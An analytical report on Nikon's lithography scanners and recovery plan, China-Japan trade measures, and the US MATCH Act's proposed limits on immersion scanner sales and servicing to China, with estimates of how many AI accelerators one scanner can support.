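The overlay figures that makers publish don't show how well a scanner will match a competitor's. Nikon promises an overlay of 4 nm or less for its newest dry ArF scanner, the NSR-S333F, but *Introducing the NSR-S333F ArF Scanner* (Nikon, 2025) defines this as the error between two machines of that model.

Canon has the same difficulty with a new KrF scanner that it also rates at 4 nm. 王 (2026) points out in *佳能新光刻机，挑战ASML？* that Canon has not disclosed whether the figure is for one machine or several working together, and that the scanner might do worse alongside ASML's. ASML's KrF and immersion scanners also share parts of their design, including the wafer stage, so a factory that buys both from ASML has less matching to do.

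A chipmaker that changes scanners must also requalify its process by proving that the altered production line still makes enough working chips. Engineers adjust masks and machine settings, run test wafers and check the finished chips. Each round of tests is slow because a wafer can take months to pass through an advanced factory, and the test wafers take up capacity that could have been used to make chips for sale. Van Gerven notes that chipmakers also care about throughput and uptime. A cheap scanner that often breaks down can cost more than it saves.

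Because of these obstacles, even an excellent machine may not sell. In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous engineer who reports 30 years in lithography, considers Nikon's immersion scanners as good as ASML's but writes that "even Nikon can't get them into advanced fabs" (chip factories). The engineer argues that control over the lithography machine's specification determines who can enter advanced chipmaking. The engineer's expertise is hard to check, and "can't" is too strong, because Intel was Nikon's main customer for ArF machines for years. But the claim is consistent with Nikon's recent sales and with the compatibility work in its recovery plan.

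### Ohmura's recovery plan

Yasuhiro Ohmura, who came from Nikon's chipmaking equipment business, became chief executive in April 2026. His plan to fiscal 2030, which ends in March 2031, would raise the precision equipment division's annual sales from a forecast ¥188 billion in the current year to ¥290 billion, and its operating profit from ¥12 billion to ¥33 billion.

Nikon plans to spend up to ¥800 billion over the five years, 90% of it on growth. More than half of that growth spending, or at least ¥360 billion if Nikon spends the full amount, will go to lithography, digital cinema cameras and large metal 3D printers. Lithography will therefore share the money with the 3D printing business, which caused most of the loss. Jiji Press' *Nikon to Focus Investment on Semiconductor Business* (2026) reports the ¥360 billion figure and quotes Ohmura as saying that lithography "will have a large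 volume".

Ohmura's main offer to chipmakers is a lower price. He told Nikkei that Nikon can undercut ASML because it makes many parts in-house, a practice usually seen as a weakness in accounts of Nikon's decline. He also argues that chipmakers would prefer to have two suppliers to keep prices down. Tom's Hardware puts the average price of ASML's advanced immersion machines at about $82.5 million, or ¥12.8 billion at the exchange rate Nikon uses in its forecasts. If the planned ¥102 billion rise in annual sales came from immersion scanners alone, Nikon would need to sell about eight more a year at ASML's price, or ten at a 20% discount. That is less than a tenth of what ASML shipped in 2025, but Nikon has sold that many only once in the past four years.

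ASML's success could help Nikon. Shilov reports that demand for lithography equipment is likely to exceed supply in 2027 and 2028. Chipmakers facing a long wait have more reason to accept the work of matching a second maker's machines to the ones they already use.

Nikon is also developing a new immersion platform, with a new lens and wafer stage, that should work more easily alongside ASML's machines. Chiang's *Nikon aims to reclaim market share with ASML-compatible ArF immersion lithography system* dates its introduction to fiscal 2028 (April 2028 to March 2029). Nikon's *Financial Results for the 2nd Quarter* (2025) gives that year for a prototype, developed with a major chipmaker. If only a prototype arrives then, the platform may contribute little to sales before the plan ends.

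For now Nikon is relying on existing designs. The NSR-S333F combines the platform of its best immersion scanner, the NSR-S636E, with improved dry optics, and processes at least 300 wafers an hour. Like Nikon's other dry scanners, it needs no licence under Japan's scanner item. The S333F will soon have a new competitor, as Canon is returning to dry ArF scanners after 24 years and planned to take orders from early December 2026. 快科技's *时隔24年重返DUV光刻机市场！佳能新机精度4nm* (2026) gives Canon's machine the same 65 nm resolution and 4 nm overlay as Nikon's. Japanese media put its output at 235 wafers an hour, but Canon has not published a figure.

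Nikon's other new products are for advanced packaging, which connects several chips, such as an AI processor and its memory, in one unit. Nikon's *Development of a 1.5 µm Resolution Digital Lithography System* (2026) describes the DSP-100, which draws wiring on large panels without a mask. Its lines are 1,000 nm wide, as were those of Nikon's first commercial stepper in 1980. Nikon plans to release a faster model, the DSP-110, in April 2027. It has a resolution of 1,500 nm and handles 72 panels an hour. In October 2026 Nikon won a subsidy to develop a 500 nm version from NEDO, a Japanese state agency that funds industrial technology. FACTA is sceptical of this strategy because Canon is already ahead in packaging and Nikon will also face Orc Manufacturing, a strong Japanese specialist in machines that draw patterns directly.

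Few orders have followed so far. By May 2026 Nikon had shipped the first NSR-S333F and received its first order for the DSP-100. Nikon's *Q&A of Financial Results for the Year Ended March 31, 2026* (2026) reports "specific requests and inquiries" from several major chipmakers about the NSR-S333F and the immersion NSR-S636E. Soon afterwards, Ohmura said talks with chipmakers in the US and Asia were close to producing purchase orders. In its October notice, Nikon raised its full-year profit forecast but did not mention any new scanner orders.

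### Japan's trade with China

Nikon's sales are a poor guide to Japan's exports of chipmaking equipment to China, which also include deposition, cleaning and etching machines. China reportedly received around 30% of Japan's equipment exports when METI announced the controls, and Tokyo Electron and Kokusai Electric expected little effect on their sales.

China imposed several trade measures on Japanese companies in 2026. *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that in June China added 20 Japanese entities to its export control list and another 20 to a watchlist. China cited national security for the additions. Both lists concern Chinese exports of dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses.

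Since 8 September, companies importing Japanese dichlorosilane into China have had to leave cash deposits of up to 99.2% with customs, according to ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026). Chipmakers use this chemical to lay down thin films of silicon and other materials, and Japan is the leading producer of the ultrapure grade that chips require. China says that Japanese producers, including Shin-Etsu Chemical, sold it at unfairly low prices and harmed Chinese industry. The deposits are provisional while the investigation continues. Japan protested and said it would respond appropriately.

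Officially, neither the June listings nor the September deposits are a response to Japan's chip controls or to the dispute over Taiwan, but the timing suggests a link to Taiwan. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's military could intervene if China used force against the island, and relations have been strained since. The June listings came seven months after that remark but almost three years after the chip controls took effect. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News also describes the dichlorosilane investigation as one of various Chinese measures against Japan.

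Dichlorosilane is more closely connected to chips, and China may have chosen it partly to help its own producers or to put pressure on Japan's chip industry. But deposits on it would be an odd way to retaliate for the chip controls, because they also raise costs for Chinese chipmakers, especially those that need extra films for multiple patterning. The June listings are probably a response to the Taiwan dispute. The deposits look like partly a response to that dispute and partly protection for Chinese producers, and the chip controls at most influenced which product China chose.

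## The MATCH Act and what a second supplier means for AI computing power

Nikon expects to sell three immersion scanners in the year to March 2027, while ASML expects to ship about 130 in 2026. But three scanners can print many AI chips. The MATCH Act, a US bill, would stop both companies from selling immersion scanners to Chinese chipmakers.

### From one scanner to AI chips

*The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, puts the speed of the ASML scanner that Chinese firms mostly bought in 2024 at 275 to 330 wafers an hour. At 275, a scanner running nonstop would make about 200,000 exposures a month. Real scanners stop for maintenance, test wafers and gaps in production. If a scanner spends 75% of its time on wafers for sale, it makes about 150,000 exposures a month on them.

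A wafer of 7 nm chips goes through more than 80 lithography steps, but the coarser ones can use dry scanners. According to AEI, the roughly dozen finest layers need two to four immersion exposures each, or 24 to 48 in all. A SemiWiki forum post likewise infers four exposures for each of the first two wiring layers at SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Some other layers probably need a single immersion exposure, so 40 immersion exposures per wafer is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, one scanner supports production of about 3,750 wafers a month.

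AI chips are large. Assume a die (a single chip cut from the wafer) of 650 square millimetres, about three quarters of the largest field a scanner can print. Roughly 80 whole dies of that size fit on a 300 mm wafer. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* cites an estimate of 0.14 for the defect density of SMIC's 7 nm process, presumably per square centimetre, the usual unit. If defects fall at random and any defect ruins a die, the share of working dies is:

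yield = e^(−defect density × die area) = e^(−0.14 × 6.5) ≈ 40%

That leaves 32 working dies per wafer, or 120,000 a month. If an AI accelerator (the finished processor unit) contains two dies, one scanner supports about 60,000 accelerators a month. CFR, another American think tank, reports that researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek rated Huawei's Ascend 910C at 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100. By that estimate, a month's output would match the performance of about 36,000 H100s.

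Each row below changes one value and keeps the others fixed.

| Quantity | Value used | Range | Accelerators a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures per hour | 275 | 275 to 330 | 60,000 to 72,000 |
| Time spent on wafers for sale | 75% | 60% to 90% | 48,000 to 72,000 |
| Immersion exposures per wafer | 40 | 60 to 24 | 40,000 to 100,000 |
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 60 to 100 | 45,000 to 75,000 |
| Yield | 40% | 20% to 63% | 30,000 to 95,000 |

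Yield changes the result most. The low figure of 20% is AEI's estimate for SMIC's more difficult 5 nm process. The formula gives 63% with half as many defects, roughly the level at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. The research firm SemiAnalysis also identifies raising yield as an important way for SMIC to make more Huawei chips without giving them a larger share of its capacity.

AEI reports that Huawei is aiming for 1.6 million logic dies in 2026. On these assumptions, one scanner could support about 1.4 million a year, and six would be enough to meet the target even with the worst value in every row. *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026) reports that China has 343 immersion machines, of which 270 are ASML scanners capable of 7 nm production. Many of these machines print other chips, and a factory needs spares, but a shortage of scanners is evidently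 not limiting Huawei's AI chip production today.

AEI names memory and packaging as the other two bottlenecks, and a scanner ban may affect memory first. AI accelerators need large amounts of memory, and the Chinese memory maker CXMT is expanding toward about 350,000 wafers a month without any EUV machines. Tom's Hardware concludes that CXMT's growth depends on how many immersion scanners it can get.

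### What the bill would require

The U.S. House Select Committee on the CCP found that current controls bar particular Chinese companies from getting the most advanced DUV machines but otherwise allow many of them into China. The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, introduced in the House on 2 April 2026, would replace these controls with two sets of restrictions.

One ban in the MATCH Act applies to the whole of China and covers every immersion scanner, "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". The Japanese and Dutch rules now cover only scanners with an overlay of 2.4 nm or less. The ban's only exception is for existing factories in China that foreign companies own and run.

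The other applies to factories that make advanced chips and to factories connected with SMIC, Huawei, CXMT, two other large Chinese chipmakers or any Chinese toolmaker. The US would deny them almost any equipment it can claim authority over. This could hurt Nikon too, because it would cover dry ArF scanners, which need no licence under Japan's scanner item.

Both sets of restrictions include servicing, which the bill defines broadly to cover repairs, spare parts work, calibration, software updates, remote troubleshooting, training and advice on good maintenance practice.

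US officials would have 150 days from enactment to persuade Japan, the Netherlands and any other supplier country to adopt equivalent controls. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" to comply. After that, the US would have to impose its own controls on equipment from any country that had not complied, either directly or by restricting the American parts in that equipment. The House bill would expire after five years.

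The US Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), introduced on 13 April, has the same deadline but puts more weight on diplomacy. Before the US acts alone, officials must certify that talks have failed and that further delay would materially undermine national security.

Both versions extend the Foreign Direct Product Rule to cover foreign machines with any controlled American content, as well as machines containing chips presumably designed or made with American technology. Modern scanners contain many chips, so Nikon could not avoid the rule simply by replacing American lasers with ones from Gigaphoton, a Japanese supplier.

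### The bill's progress since April

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in April. An amendment removed the countrywide ban on cryogenic etch tools, which cut into wafers at very low temperatures. Tom's Hardware describes immersion scanners as the only equipment still under a countrywide ban, but the April text also named cobalt deposition machines and tools for making vertical connections through chips.

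In July, members of Congress moved to add the MATCH Act and two other chip bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. China objected, as Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. By late November, the Senate's defence bill included the MATCH Act with a provision to end servicing, according to @lithos_graphein, the pseudonymous lithography engineer.

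Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills.

The MATCH Act is not yet law as of 5 December 2026. The final text of the defence bill had not been released as of 4 December, and both chambers and the president must approve it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the MATCH Act will probably become law if it stays in the bill. If the president signed it on 31 December, Japan would have until 30 May 2027 to match the controls, or until late August with the extension.

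Faisal also reports that negotiators softened the servicing rules, so that ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing a ban. The April bills already made servicing subject to a licence, but required officials to refuse applications. The change matters only if the final text drops the requirement to refuse, and its effect would then depend on how many licences the US grants.

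### Whether Nikon could replace ASML

The argument for including Japan predates the bill. *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (Khan, 2019) noted that only Dutch and Japanese companies sell the essential lithography equipment, and discussed coordinated export controls. If only the Netherlands stopped sales, Chinese chipmakers could turn to Nikon.

Chinese chipmakers could not get nearly enough machines from Nikon. AEI estimates that Chinese firms bought about 90 immersion scanners from ASML in 2024. Nikon sold 11 to all its customers in its best recent year and none in the year to March 2026. An earlier Tom's Hardware article on a possible European ban describes Nikon and Canon as short of capacity or unwilling to challenge Dutch policy. Chinese factories would also have to match Nikon's machines to their ASML ones and requalify their processes. METI could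 also refuse the export licences.

Nikon therefore could not replace ASML for the whole Chinese chip industry, but making AI chips takes only a small share of its scanners. Nikon's NSR-S635E is about as fast as the ASML machine in the estimate above, so three NSR-S635Es could in principle support about 180,000 accelerators a month, compared with the 800,000 that Huawei reportedly shipped in all of 2025.

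Japan's cooperation matters most if the US succeeds in cutting off servicing for ASML's scanners in China. While those scanners keep running, three more from Nikon would add only about 1% to the 270 that China can already use for 7 nm chips. They would matter far more if ASML's machines began to fail for lack of servicing. A Chinese chipmaker could then equip a small production line entirely with Nikon scanners and have Nikon maintain them. It would have to requalify its process, but it would not have to align layers printed by Nikon scanners with layers printed by ASML's.

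Japan already has the power to refuse such sales, but The Next Web notes that the bill would require it to expand its 2023 controls. Refusing every immersion scanner sale to Chinese-owned factories would be hard to reconcile with METI's case-by-case licensing and its position that the controls target no particular country. China could also respond with new trade measures.

CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* argues that Japan and the Netherlands cannot simply join an American scheme, because the legal changes would be slow and difficult and neither country's domestic politics favour moving closer to Washington. It adds that allies may resent a mandate from Congress more than a negotiated deal. AEI supports the controls but accepts that allies could see direct US enforcement as overreach.

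The legal obstacle may be smaller in Japan than CSIS suggests. In 2023 METI turned its published draft into binding controls in 114 days by amending a ministerial order. It could remove the overlay limit for scanners the same way. Matching the American restrictions on named companies and all their equipment would be harder.

Japan also has influence over Chinese chipmaking through companies other than Nikon. In 2022, Tokyo Electron held 89% of the world market for machines that coat wafers with photoresist and develop it. Four Japanese companies supply 72.5% of ArF photoresist, while Chinese suppliers have under 1% of the market for ArF immersion photoresist. A Dutch ban would therefore work better with Japan's support, even if Nikon left the lithography business.

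### The dispute over servicing

China's existing scanners could print far more AI chips than Huawei plans to make, so a ban on new ones would do little to reduce Huawei's output in the short term. AEI therefore wants to restrict servicing as well. It says the machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and that ASML often does this on site.

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron engineers work full-time in Chinese factories, calibrating machines and replacing parts. Some experts it cites think all the machines could be unusable within a year without this help. That estimate may be too high, because the factories have been preparing with independent engineers and parts from unofficial sellers. Tom's Hardware reports that current rules let ASML provide basic maintenance but restrict upgrades.

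The engineer @lithos_graphein supports limiting Chinese chip production but thinks ending service would backfire. Chinese companies would then maintain and take apart about 350 immersion scanners, worth over $25 billion. The engineer worries even more about the data the machines produce, which ASML uses to improve its designs and which the chipmakers cannot see. With that data, a Chinese toolmaker could learn how to develop a competitive scanner.

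Chinese companies can already take a scanner apart if they are willing to lose its production. Ending service would give them less to lose, because a broken scanner that nobody can repair has little other use. But taking a machine apart would not enable them to build more. War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy website, makes this point about ASML's EUV machines, which also depend on specialised suppliers and maintenance skills. The argument about data is harder to dismiss, though it rests on one engineer's account. A licence system could reduce the risk by keeping ASML's staff in some factories, but those factories would keep making chips.

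### China's own scanners

Another objection is that export bans push China to build its own equipment sooner. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* finds that the controls have made China's drive for self-sufficiency more urgent and unified. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) reports that Chinese factories bought 35% of their equipment from domestic suppliers in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier.

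In lithography the share was only 18%, mostly in packaging tools and older types of machine. China also now requires at least half the equipment for new production capacity to come from domestic suppliers. Chinese toolmakers therefore have a guaranteed market with or without the MATCH Act, and this probably limits how much a further ban would speed up their progress.

The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported in July 2026 that a state-backed company, which Reuters identified as Shanghai Aishengna, had begun making immersion scanners. The company plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT will use the first ones for testing. It has published no figures for speed or overlay. Many important parts come from Japan, and late deliveries have limited production in 2026.

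According to Bits&Chips, a Dutch technology magazine, a working Chinese scanner probably processes only a handful of wafers an hour, whereas a commercial one needs to process about 100. At ten wafers an hour each, all 20 machines planned for 2027 would together process fewer wafers than one ASML scanner, and at 100 they would process about as many as seven.

*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) gives 2035 as the median date for large-scale commercial use of Chinese immersion scanners, with a range of 2032 to 2038. The forecast is based on ASML's history and leaves out Nikon because ASML has 98.7% of the market. Nikon moved from dry to immersion machines in about six years, which suggests that this step can be quicker, although Nikon already had two decades of experience in lithography. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects fully Chinese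 DUV machines by 2030.

### What limits on scanners can do

The effect on China's chip output depends mainly on servicing. If ASML stops selling new scanners but continues to maintain the old ones, China can still make more AI chips by reassigning machines from other products or improving its yield. Raising yield from 40% to 63% would increase output by more than half. SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them, although memory and packaging would limit how many became usable accelerators.

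If servicing also ended, output would fall as machines failed, perhaps sharply within a year or two. China could then repair its ASML machines itself, build its own scanners or look for another supplier. A ban that included Japan would stop China from turning to Nikon and could also slow its own scanner production by cutting off Japanese parts. Such a ban could restrict China's supply of AI chips for most of a decade if Low and colleagues are right about the mid-2030s, but for only about three years if Patel is right.

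AEI says China now produces 1 to 2% as much chip capacity as the US and its partners, so slower growth would leave Chinese AI companies with much less domestic computing power than their American competitors. Governments could use the extra time to negotiate rules for advanced AI or develop ways to check compliance, but equipment limits alone do neither.

Limits on scanners in China do not affect chips that already exist. Most of the accelerators Huawei shipped in 2025 used dies from wafers that TSMC had made before US sanctions. Chinese companies can also obtain foreign chips through smugglers or rent computing power in data centres abroad.

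The other two bills in the defence package address some of these gaps. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips overseas. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Tracking a chip's location can help reveal smuggling, but not whether its owner is training a dangerous model or running an ordinary chatbot.
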